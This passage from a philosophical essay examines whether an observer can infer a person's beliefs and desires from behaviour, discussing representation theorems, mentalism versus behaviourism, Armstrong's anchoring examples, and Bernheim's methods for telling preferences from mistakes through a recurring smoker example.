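Meacham and Weisberg object more generally to building decision theory on these theorems, because something can be representable in a certain way without being that way. One can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Or suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing his preferences. He now thinks a certain plan will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

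Lewis could say that no such Holmes is possible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds an assumption connecting preferences to beliefs and desires, and that the assumption must be either a claim about how people's minds work or a definition.

They argue that the claim that people maximise expected utility is badly supported as a claim about people's minds. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. One can always explain such choices by adding a love of bargains or a horror of insects to the utilities, but then "utility" means whatever remains of a preference once belief has been taken out. A claim that people approximately maximise expected utility is safer, but other theories at the same level of detail, such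 as prospect theory, predict their choices better.

The assumption does no better as a definition. If "utility" means the number in the theorem, people whose preferences break the axioms have no utilities. Everyone else maximises expected utility automatically, so telling them to do it is empty advice. Meacham and Weisberg would instead start from the ordinary notions of confidence and desire and let psychologists make them more precise.

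The advice to maximize expected utility may not need representation theorems. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes probabilities and utilities as given and justifies a version of the expected utility rule using dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that does better however things turn out. That argument could help someone who knows what she wants, but it could not help an observer work out what she wants.

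### A choice of three failures

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson grant much of this for the sake of argument. They suppose that decision theory correctly describes what beliefs and desires are, and ask whether an interpreter could then deduce Karl's from the physical facts. The interpreter would have to work out Karl's preferences from his behaviour, then use a representation theorem to derive his beliefs and desires from them. They argue that every existing theorem either allows too many interpretations, demands too much of people, or requires information that the physical facts don't contain. They therefore dispute step 4, that the constraints single out one interpretation.

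Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson used, leaves too much open. In it, preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Here is an invented example, in which a woman has applied for a job and the utilities measure how good or bad each piece of news would be:

| | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, first account | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
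| She doesn't, first account | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| She gets the job, second account | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| She doesn't, second account | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |

The first account becomes the second if we multiply each probability by 1 + u/6, where u is the utility, and divide the utility by the same amount. We can do this for every proposition she considers without reversing any of her preferences, provided that nothing has a utility of −6 or less. Yet she expects to fail in the first account and to succeed in the second, where she also cares less about success and dreads failure more.

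Savage's theory avoids this through more demanding axioms, which require that, for every outcome, there is an act that leads to it whatever happens. Even a weaker version would require an act with the same result whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. If people had to rank such acts to have beliefs and desires, nobody would have any.

Other theorists add information. James Joyce adds a separate ranking of how confident a person is of various things, but this is part of what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals, such as whether the person would rather learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine, or that if dinner is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice between meals would reveal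 which conditional she would rather learn.

They think charity can't make the project work either. To determine what Karl should believe on his evidence, the interpreter has to know facts about Karl's mind, namely what his evidence is and what he believed before he got it.

### Elliott's reply

In defence, Elliott argues that Lewis never relied on representation theorems. Elliott accepts that rational roles partly define beliefs and desires, but rejects the assumption that the interpreter must go from choices to preferences and then to beliefs and desires. Lewis's interpreter looks at how Karl would behave after different experiences. Karl might be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose, even if he never sees one.

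What Karl would choose from a shorter list of options may not show what he prefers now. Elliott imagines him cycling towards someone in the wrong lane. Karl's first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. But if he discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. What he learned about the road would have led him to choose the option he now likes least.

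Elliott also answers the charge of circularity by arguing that the interpreter can work out Karl's experiences and beliefs together, without knowing the experiences first. A state that round objects normally cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but a worse one if it never leads to the belief that something round is there. This answer seems right, since solving two equations for two unknowns isn't circular, though the equations have a single solution only if they contain enough information.

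There isn't enough in Karl's experiences and behaviour, as Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, himself argues. Suppose Karl owns an orchard, and consider three possibilities in which he has the same experiences and does the same things all his life. They differ only in what happens to the orchard after his death. The numbers are Elliott's, and the orchard is added for illustration:

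| Fate of the orchard | Probability, first account | Value, first account | Probability, second account | Value, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut down | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Neglected | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Tended | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

In the first account, Karl most wants somebody to tend the orchard and thinks this is the most likely of the three. In the second, he wants this least and is sure it won't happen. The probability-weighted average value is 7 in both accounts, so whatever he experiences, they predict the same behaviour.

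Lewis knew about this problem, which is why he wanted limits on which desires are intelligible. In Elliott's reading, fit with experience and behaviour comes first, and the limits mainly decide between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott also argues that such ties are more widespread than Lewis thought, so much depends on the limits, yet Lewis only sketched them. Elliott is probably right that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson attack an argument Lewis didn't make. But that argument was an attempt to prove that the constraints single out one interpretation, and without it that claim remains a conjecture.

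### Charity and the four smokers

Each smoker model can now face Lewis's two constraints, with rationalization first taken strictly.

| Model | Does she always choose what is best by her own desires? | Are her desires intelligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Yes, since everything ties at 0 | No, nobody is indifferent to everything |
| Contented-smoker | Yes | Yes, if they are a few ordinary tastes |
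| Lapsing-quitter | Not after coffee | Yes |
| Inverted | Never | No, once the model covers her whole life |

Under strict rationalization, the black-box model scores perfectly and the lapsing quitter scores lower. Charity about desires rules out the black-box model. It also rules out the degenerate form of the contented smoker, who has a separate want for every situation, because those wants are as contrived as the one about Mondays. The inverted model fails both tests. Hating cigarettes is intelligible, but a woman who always did what she liked least would also have to hate eating, sleeping and avoiding injury.

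If rationalization requires only a modicum of rationality, as Lewis intended, the model of her as a lapsing quitter satisfies it too. Charity then doesn't favor either that model or the one of her as a contented smoker, because in her place some of us would enjoy the cigarettes and others would be trying to stop. When several interpretations tie for best, Lewis says we may either ascribe only what they have in common or, more daringly, ascribe everything that any of them contains. Here the first option gives her only the desire to tell her sister that she would like to quit, and the second gives her both a desire to smoke and a desire not to.

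The case from charity against the inverted model is an argument rather than a stipulation, because it is based on how people use the word "want". If a number is always as low as the smoker can make it, it measures what she avoids, so "reward" is the wrong label. With the label corrected, the inverted model is the contented-smoker model in an odd notation, and the flipped quitter model is the ordinary quitter model. This argument gives no reason to prefer the contented-smoker model or the quitter model, because "want" is used correctly in both, so an interpreter who declared that charity favours one of them would be stipulating.

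Even against the inverted model, the argument is only about what the word "want" means. Someone could define "want*" as whatever a person reliably avoids, and could then correctly say that the smoker wants* to be hit by a bus. Her friends should still pull her out of the road, but their reason has to be that what she wants matters and what she wants* doesn't, which no definition of "want" can establish.

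## Whether preferences must correspond to something in the mind

Lewis assumed that a correct interpretation of Karl describes something going on inside him. Many economists instead treat a preference as a convenient summary of a person's choices, and on their view it would be a mistake to look for it in the person's head.

A criterion of psychological reality would require each preference in a model to match a state or process in the person that does roughly what the preference does in the model. If the model explains a smoker's walk to the shop by a wish for cigarettes, something in the smoker must represent cigarettes and have helped cause the walk.

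A model of preferences can predict perfectly without corresponding to anything in the mind. Similarly, a sailor can use a tide table compiled from old records to find out when the harbour will be deep enough, though no part of the table corresponds to the Moon's gravity. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, borrow two terms for this distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model gets the phenomena right, and a homeomorphic model also gets the underlying processes right.

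### Electrons and cappuccinos

Dietrich and List give the example of one of them leaving his office for Starbucks because he wanted coffee and believed that Starbucks had some and the office didn't. Behaviourists hold that "wanted" and "believed" only redescribe patterns in his behaviour. Mentalists hold that the words refer to mental states that are as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly.

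In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism. They argued that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices. By that standard, the contented-smoker and lapsing-quitter models are the same theory written in different notation.

Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise decide to use only choices as evidence and still have a theory about minds. Their own argument for mentalism has three premises:

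1. Our best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and the theories couldn't be true without them.
2. In a normal science, if the best theory couldn't be true unless something existed, scientists should provisionally accept that it exists, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theory.
3. Economics is a normal science.

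Economists should therefore provisionally accept preferences as real. Someone could accept this and still doubt that preferences are mental. Dietrich and List answer that a mental state is, at least in part, a state that plays a certain role, and that the role of a preference is to motivate action.

Like Dennett, they find wants and beliefs far easier to work with than physical detail, even for predicting which room a hungry cat will go to, so they don't mean that economists should study neurons.

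The argument is valid, but it needs a best theory to start from. The first premise looks less secure than it did in 2016, because Centaur and CORE predict so well without any component for wants. A mentalist can fairly say that the best theory must also explain behaviour, but he then needs a standard other than prediction to identify that theory. The second premise doesn't help when two theories are equally good. The contented-smoker and lapsing-quitter models both contain a function that plays the role of a preference, so the premise gives us reason to believe that the smoker has wants, but no way to tell which ones.

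Dietrich and List discuss a tie of this kind, in which another of Sen's polite diners may be obeying a norm or may have preferences about eating apples in particular company. They insist that one explanation can be correct even if his choices fit both, and recommend collecting more evidence, such as what he says and what he does elsewhere. That evidence should rule out many rival explanations, but it can't distinguish between those that predict the same words and actions in every situation. For those, an observer would need evidence about what happens inside him.

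### Everything that moves her

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that preferences are mental, and says that in economics a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. It is total because it includes everything that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

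Hausman bases this definition on how economists use the word "preference". If beliefs, constraints and preferences together determine a choice, preferences must include every influence on it other than beliefs and constraints. Preferences can't be the same as choices, because people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one winner to another, though no single voter picks the winner. A chess player cares which reply her opponent makes. Preferences also aren't judgements of self-interest, since someone may want a party to win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her.

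A total ranking has to take in more than anyone can consider. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he ate, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop might drip on his suit. So to satisfy the economists' axioms, he would have to rank entire states of the world. Hausman accepts that nobody can do this and calls the complete ranking an idealization, so on his own account the ranking matches something in the mind only roughly.

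Counting everything that moves the smoker creates a worse problem. Her craving for a cigarette after coffee then counts along with her wish to quit, and her total ranking at that moment puts the cigarette first. Even a perfectly accurate account of this ranking would make her look like a contented smoker. Hausman himself says that the standard model is uninformative when the interesting question is how desires, intentions and self-command interact, as it surely is for the smoker.

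### Tea before a meeting

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that economists should interpret preferences behaviourally even if they want to explain choices in everyday terms. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down for a meeting on the second day. The desires he cites are coarse-grained, because they concern coffee or nerves in general.

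To make her choices consistent, a decision theorist has to split the options, as Maurice split staying at home, according to whether she has a meeting, is running late, or would use up the last tea bag. In the resulting model, she has preferences for options such as "coffee on a morning with no meeting and plenty of time."

Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes toward options described in such detail. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of coffee. She would have made tea if there had been a meeting, but she never evaluated the whole situation. An economist can still describe her consistently if "she prefers this option" means only that she does or would choose it.

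The detailed preference wouldn't explain much anyway. If a child says she swapped one picture card for another because she preferred it, we learn almost nothing. We want to know whether she liked the picture or needed the card to complete a set. Thoma thinks we can infer coarse desires like these from a pattern of choices just as safely as from a pattern of detailed attitudes. So she accepts that there are desires in the mind but denies that they are the preferences in an economist's model.

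People sometimes act against their preferences, so their choices may be a poor guide to their desires. Thoma answers that in those cases the preference wouldn't have explained the choice, so the explanation loses nothing by leaving it out. This is a good answer if the aim is to explain why someone smoked a cigarette despite preferring not to, but it doesn't help a friend choosing a birthday present, who wants to know about the kind of preference that failed to produce the choice.

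In reply to Thoma, Hausman argues that an economist needs to describe the options only in as much detail as the application requires, and that choices are no more finely described than attitudes. Someone who had recorded Thoma's drinks for months would still be surprised when she had tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. Hausman also objects to defining preference by what a person would choose. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Saying that he would take the toast means predicting what he would do if he believed that both were on offer, and he counts that kind of disposition as already a mental preference.

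The point about detail seems right, because both sides are idealising. But it doesn't fully resolve the case of the half-asleep coffee drinker, who may not have had any attitude to the whole option at all. The second objection assumes that a disposition that depends on beliefs must be mental, at least in people.

### Two diners and a hiring committee

Guala's *Preferences* rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. In its example against behaviourism, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he believes is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so a preference can't be a choice. Thoma would describe the options as each man sees them, which solves the problem but puts beliefs into the description of what they chose.

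For Guala, a preference is a belief-dependent disposition. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and people knew this long before chemists could say why. Guala writes the general form as

C [+ causal basis] → B,

where C is the circumstances, including beliefs, and B is the behaviour. The brackets mean that we can state the disposition without knowing what produces it. Suppose Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza. The next time somebody offers him one, his stomach turns. The time after that, he remembers being ill and decides against it. By the third time, he refuses out of habit. The mechanism differs on each occasion, but it is correct to say throughout that he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

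Sometimes the mechanism behind preferences isn't psychological. Suppose a buyer is choosing among three cars based on comfort, speed and price. To save effort, she compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on more of these features. The first car beats the second on comfort and speed, the second beats the third on comfort and price, and the third beats the first on speed and price, so her preferences form a cycle. A hiring committee of three can produce the same cycle by voting on two candidates at a time, even if each member has a consistent ranking. The buyer might avoid the cycle by weighing the three features properly, but the committee has to change its voting rule.

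This account fits the way scientists actually use choice theory, which they also apply to mice that work for water and to hermit crabs deciding whether to leave a shell under electric shock. Dietrich and List could call all the underlying states mental, but Guala objects that no science of the mind explains crabs, committees and people together. (Hausman accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, and now offers his own account only for human beings.)

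Dispositions alone do very little to distinguish the four models of the smoker, because a policy is a list of dispositions and all four models share her policy. Guala excludes behaviour that doesn't respond to costs at all, and gives Vincent's cocaine habit as an example. But he adds that even addicts usually respond somewhat to the price, and the smoker would probably skip her coffee cigarette for $50. The models could be distinguished by the causal basis in the brackets, which Guala leaves to psychologists when the chooser is a person.

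### A quarter of a random number

In a 2018 post, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong asked what an observer could learn from the causal basis. Algorithmic equivalence is the principle that two programs count as the same if they always give the same output for the same input. Armstrong drops this principle and supposes that the observer has the program's code, or a brain scan that reveals as much.

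The example is anchoring. Somebody sees an object X, hears a random number n between 0 and 99, and says what he would pay:

price = ¾V(X) + ¼n,

where V(X) is a valuation that doesn't depend on the number. If he values a keyboard at £40, he offers £35 after hearing 20 and £50 after hearing 80.

Three subroutines help produce the price a person names for an object. One estimates how much he needs it, another registers his emotional reaction to it, and the third compares it with similar objects. The code shows where a random number he has just heard enters the process. If it enters through the estimate of need or the comparison, Armstrong calls its effect an error, because a random number doesn't change how much anybody needs a keyboard. If it enters through the emotional reaction, one could make a weak case that he enjoys naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. A scream would also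 enter through the emotional reaction, and nobody would be surprised if it affected how he felt.

### The wheel and the nuts

Armstrong's 2019 model in *Anchoring vs taste* replaces these impressions with a rule. An agent, H, consists of a modeller and an assessor, and both receive everything H sees. The modeller picks out the facts that matter and sends them to the assessor with a question. The assessor returns a price, and H announces it.

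H watches one of two film scenes about a bar of chocolate, then says how much it would spend on the same bar. In the first scene, somebody wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel, which stops at £0.01 or £100. H says £1 after seeing £0.01 and £3 after seeing £100. In the second scene, somebody bites into the bar and reveals whether it has nuts. H says £1 if the bar is plain and £3 if it has nuts. Judged only by H's answers, the two cases look alike, since in each one detail of the film triples the amount H would spend.

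The two cases differ internally. After the wheel scene, the modeller asks only what a bar of chocolate is worth, but the number still affects the price because the assessor has received the film too. After the other scene, the modeller asks the same question and also says whether the bar has nuts.

Even with all this in view, the observer has no verdict until he adds an assumption, which the post calls α: if the modeller doesn't pass on a key variable, that variable is not relevant to the agent's reward function. The effect of the wheel then comes out as a bias. The taste for nuts is probably a preference. (Only probably, because α excludes variables and never admits one. An agent might pass on the wheel's number because it wrongly believes that wheels are good judges of chocolate.)

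Now take a second agent, H′, that announces the same prices after the same scenes but has the messages the other way round.

| Agent | Scene | What the modeller sends | Prices | Verdict under α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Wheel | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |
| H | Nuts | The question, and whether there are nuts | £1 or £3 | Probably a preference |
| H′ | Wheel | The question, and whether the wheel gave £0.01 or £100 | £1 or £3 | Probably a preference |
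| H′ | Nuts | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |

H′ apparently cares about the wheel, and the nuts only distort its judgement. Armstrong accepts that verdict but wouldn't call H′ human.

The same rule could separate two of the smoker models that have tied on every other test. Suppose that after the smoker has coffee, her modeller's output is only the question of whether a cigarette is worth having, and the coffee affects the assessor directly. Under α, the coffee's influence is a bias, as in the lapsing-quitter model. If the modeller's output instead includes the fact that she has just had coffee, because cigarettes taste better with it, the contented-smoker model looks more plausible. Her behaviour could be the same in both cases. *Three anchorings* describes a harder case, in which people pay less for chocolate because the seller is rude. Under α, whether that is a bias would depend on whether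 the output of the buyer's modeller includes the seller's rudeness.

Somebody could reject α and propose the reverse, that only the influences which bypass the modeller reveal what a person wants. This is absurd for chocolate, and it would make anchoring, which nearly everyone considers a bias, a preference. But many people believe something like it in other matters. If a man blushes whenever a certain colleague comes in, his friends may trust the blush over his considered opinion that he isn't interested. Studying the man's brain more closely wouldn't show which rule to use, because both rules start from the same facts about how it works.

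### What the agent expects of itself

The sequel to the 2018 post, also called *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, contains a test that seems less arbitrary. Here the agent can plan ahead, so it has a model of its own later behaviour, and that model leaves out the random number. For instance, it might expect to offer £40 for the keyboard whatever number it hears. Armstrong suggests that this prediction, though wrong about the agent's behaviour, may be the right account of what the agent values, in which case the effect of the number is a bias. The test therefore defines the agent's reward function as the one it models itself as having.

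However, if someone's model of himself leaves out a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor is a bias, since people can be unaware of their tastes as well as their biases. A man may not realise that he enjoys parties more when his brother is there, but it would be odd to conclude that his brother's company merely biases him in favour of parties.

A second version of the test deals with this. The agent can act in advance to stop its later self from seeing the number, and it does so when it knows about the number's effect but not otherwise. Armstrong thinks it very reasonable to say that this agent opposes its own anchoring. A smoker who switched to tea because she knew what coffee does to her would be acting in much the same way.

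This is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Suppose a man crosses the road to avoid a beggar because he knows he would give the beggar money if their eyes met. By the same test, his generosity is a bias, but many people would say the bias is whatever made him cross the road. A contented-agent model could also explain the blocking by adding a preference for it.

Self-models also change. A commenter described a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it gives him what he really wants, although the experience stays the same. Armstrong replied that it is indeterminate in principle whether a drive is a value or a bias, but that we can make some good judgements in practice.

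Asking people about themselves may not recover an undistorted self-model either. *What have I just done?* reports experiments in which anchors shifted people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgements of other people's. An irrelevant number could therefore distort a self-report meant to reveal that number's influence.

### What a scan could settle

Brain and process data could settle many questions about mechanisms. They might show whether a number entered through an emotional reaction or a comparison with similar goods, and whether a person is built more like H or H′. They could also show that a model that predicts well is only paramorphic.

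Before any of that, someone has to work out what each part of the brain does. The parts aren't labelled "need" or "modeller", and Alice's motive at the poker table was clear only because the variables in her program had names. The first 2018 post proposes labelling each part by what it does in other circumstances. For example, a part that always retrieves memories of similar objects would be labelled as the one that makes comparisons. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* adds that fMRI, which tracks brain activity, can to some extent show how the brain handles particular concepts and images. This is ordinary science, and there is no reason it shouldn't succeed.

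It still wouldn't reveal where the wants end and the planner begins. Anchoring shows this in one line of algebra:

¾V + ¼n = V + ¼(n − V).

The second term is how much the random number moves the price. An observer with the complete code can assign this term to the planner, as an error in pursuing V, or to the reward function, as a taste for quoting recent numbers. A commenter on the post suggested a third reading, in which the agent's true utility is just the emotional reaction and everything else belongs to the planner. All three readings describe the same code. Whether people have a clean valuation like V inside them at all is a further question. According to the post, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds when programs that turn rewards into behaviour replace planners.

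Another commenter doubted that looking inside adds anything, because differences in structure would always show up in behaviour if one varied the inputs enough. Armstrong replied that inferring structure from behaviour works for tidy diagrams but gets much harder once a program has a few almost irrelevant cross-connections, and that in practice a scan could reveal what behaviour alone would not. If the commenter is right, the case for an extra assumption gets stronger, because the smoker's full policy would already contain everything a scan could show, and that policy is compatible with any preferences.

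Suppose a scan showed that the smoker reaches for the packet after coffee without comparing smoking with not smoking. That would count against the contented-smoker model as a description of her mind, because the model's greedy planner compares the rewards of the available actions. But it would not by itself show that she doesn't want to smoke, since Thoma, half asleep in her kitchen, wants her coffee without comparing anything either.

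## Telling preferences from mistakes

The lapsing-quitter model treats the smoker's cigarette after coffee as a mistake, while the contented-smoker model treats it as something she wants. Both models fit perfectly, so better fit can't justify calling the cigarette a mistake. More consistent preferences are a poor justification too, because an observer can make anyone look consistent by discarding enough of their choices. A model should therefore treat a choice as a mistake only if there are other grounds for doing so.

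The economist Douglas Bernheim points out that people easily break this rule. They define a mistake as a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment from 1990. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

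Some mistakes are easy to spot. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs confused it, we can call that a mistake without knowing anything else about the household's tastes. We can't judge a choice between a mug and money this way, because which is better depends on the person's tastes.

### Purified preferences

Many economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had made no errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, rely on a version of it. They want to make people better off, as those people would themselves judge it if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control.

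In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker gave a method for calculating purified preferences. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The answers conflict with expected utility theory, which the economists regard as the right theory of how to choose. The doctor therefore fits prospect theory to the answers, replaces the patient's distorted probabilities with the true ones, removes the extra weight on losses, and keeps the rest.

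Suppose full health is worth 1 to the patient, life on medication 0.8 and death 0. Surgery has a 90% chance of restoring full health and is otherwise fatal. If the fitted model represents the patient as treating a 90% chance like a 70% chance, surgery scores 0.7, which is less than medication, and the patient would refuse it. With the probability corrected to 90%, surgery scores 0.9, so the doctor operates.

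Infante and colleagues ask what people who make Allais's pair of choices are getting wrong. These people know the odds. Someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance will, if asked, say that its chance is 1%. They choose as if they had the odds wrong only by the standard of expected utility theory, which may not describe how they reason.

### The agent in the shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes every person has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. Psychologists can explain the shell by studying attention, memory and habit, but nobody has offered a psychological explanation of the agent or its consistency. Such an explanation is needed because, as Daniel Kahneman argued in 1996, rational choices need explaining as much as irrational ones do.

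Infante and colleagues object to identifying the agent with System 2, psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking. They argue that System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems mainly to deal with problems that System 1 handles badly, so there is no obvious reason why System 2 should have a full set of consistent preferences of its own.

They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that nothing in this knowledge determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, he can follow his inclination and take whichever is displayed more prominently without making any error of reasoning. He could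 instead always take the fruit, but that choice would be arbitrary, and we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

Allais's pair of choices violates Leonard Savage's axioms, yet Savage made those choices when he first saw the problem. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered lottery tickets, reversed his second choice, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think his was the only correct way to remove the conflict.

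The objection is convincing against anyone who claims to have discovered preferences Joe already had. It is weaker against the doctor, who has to act. Infante and colleagues accept that she may *regularise* the patient's answers, which means adjusting them to fit the theory she wants to use, much as an economist mapping unemployment might assign a single address to someone with two homes. But she can't claim that the answers she changed were mistakes.

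### Never chosen when both are available

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in two papers in 2007 and 2009. An observer records what a person chooses from various menus in various situations, where a situation includes anything that might affect her choice without mattering to her in itself. He discards the situations that he has reason to distrust. Then

x ranks above y if and only if she never chooses y when x is available.

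Suppose a new employee must decide how much of her pay to put into a pension. The observer offers her every menu of two or three rates, each on two different forms. On one form, the lowest rate on the menu applies unless she ticks another box. On the other, the highest rate does. She chooses as follows:

| Rates on offer | Lowest rate is the default | Highest rate is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 3% | 0% | 3% |
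| 3%, 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 0%, 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0%, 3%, 10% | 0% | 3% |

She never chooses 10%, so the other two rates rank above it. But she sometimes chooses 0% when 3% is available and sometimes the reverse, so neither ranks above the other, and the ranking is incomplete. If the observer has reason to exclude the first form, the ranking becomes complete, in the order 3%, 0%, 10%. If he excludes the second form instead, the order is 0%, 3%, 10%.

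Monetary values become ranges. If one person gave both of the typical valuations of the mug, owning it would be worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. Buying it for her at $3 would be a good deal and at $8 a bad one. At $5, her valuations would not determine whether it was a good deal.

This way of ranking is the only one that meets the three requirements Bernheim sets for any ranking used to judge welfare. The ranking must contain no cycles. If someone never chooses y when x is available, x must rank above y. If she does choose y from some menu, nothing on that menu may rank above y, since her choice would then be a mistake that the observer should already have excluded. Together, the second and third requirements mean that x ranks above y if and only if she never chooses y when x is available.

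It also has no cycles, as long as the observer has seen her choose from the larger menus. When the tea drinker is offered all three drinks, she must choose one, say tea. She has then chosen tea when juice was available, so juice no longer ranks above tea, which breaks the cycle.

The drawback of this caution is that each extra situation the observer admits can only remove rankings. Someone who watched the employee in enough odd circumstances might end up unable to say anything about her preferences. Bernheim accepts this and considers it more honest than inventing an answer.

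The observer also has to decide beforehand what belongs to the option and what to the situation, as with Maurice's two ways of staying at home. Bernheim describes a man whose lunch order for next week depends on whether he is hungry when he places it. His choices conflict only if he doesn't care when he orders.

### Misunderstanding the options

The pension example shows how much depends on which situations the observer excludes. Bernheim and Rangel originally distrusted any situation that impaired a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. Bernheim later gave a more exact test, under which a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

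- The person's understanding of her options, or of what they lead to, conflicts with information she has.
- There is another available option that she would choose instead in a situation without that misunderstanding.

In his example, a woman called Norma has looked into two boxes, a red one containing apples and a yellow one containing pears. She now misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. Her choice may not be a mistake, since she may like pears better than apples. But if she would take the red box after looking inside again, her original choice was a mistake. This test doesn't refer to her true preferences, so it isn't circular.

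The observer would need similar evidence about the employee. Perhaps she thought her employer would pay into the pension even if she left the first form blank, although the form said otherwise, and she chooses 3% once somebody explains the form. Regret alone wouldn't be enough, because she may only have changed her mind.

Bernheim applies the same standard to other economists. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and they assumed that shoppers make mistakes when the tags leave it out. But in their own survey, shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax. The shoppers may not have been thinking about it while they shopped, but Bernheim objects that the three economists asserted this without establishing it.

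Weakness of will doesn't count as a separate kind of mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, consider someone who plans in the morning to have salad for lunch but orders pizza at lunchtime. An observer who excludes choices made on the spot will conclude that she is better off with salad, while one who excludes choices made in advance will conclude that she is better off with pizza. An observer who counts both may still be able to say that salad plus 50 cents is better for her than pizza, and that pizza plus 75 cents is better than salad. Calling the pizza a failure of will assumes that her real aim is the one she had in the morning. Many economists assume this, and Bernheim wonders whether the reason is that they are successful workaholics who think other people should be more like them.

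He makes an exception for addiction. A dopamine system in the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and addictive substances make it exaggerate the connection. On this account, a smoker who reaches for a cigarette because she smells coffee is acting on a faulty prediction. If she would decline the cigarette without the cue, both conditions hold and the cigarette is a mistake, as in the lapsing-quitter model.

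This is better evidence for that model than anything in her behaviour, but it shows a misunderstanding only in a loose sense. A woman who has smoked for thirty years can describe exactly what the next cigarette will be like. An exaggerated signal in her brain isn't obviously a false belief about the cigarette, and someone who favours the contented-smoker model could say that the signal is part of how much she wants one.

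The inverted model, in which everything she does is a mistake, does much worse on this test. Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that if a person really has some aim, there must be a conceivable situation in which she would act on it. The woman in the inverted model never acts on her aims. The flipped lapsing quitter does act on her wants after coffee, but to accept her model we would need evidence that she misunderstands nearly everything she does the rest of the time, and she could pass any quiz about what she is doing. This argument depends on Bernheim's premise that people who understand their options choose what they judge best for themselves, which is a normative assumption, though one most people would accept.

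Even so, some wants may never appear in any choice. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a woman who always splits a prize equally with her friend because she would hate to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. She badly wants someone else to take the decision from her and give her the whole prize. But if she were offered this arrangement, she would decline, because accepting would make her responsible again. Her wish seems real, but others can learn of it only if she tells them.

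### A lesson in compound interest

The choice of what to count as an error can change the verdict on a policy. In a 2015 study that Bernheim conducted with Ambuehl and Lusardi, people valued pairs of investments that paid the same amount but came with different descriptions. To explain the method, he compares $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, compounded daily, with a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Since

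10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97,

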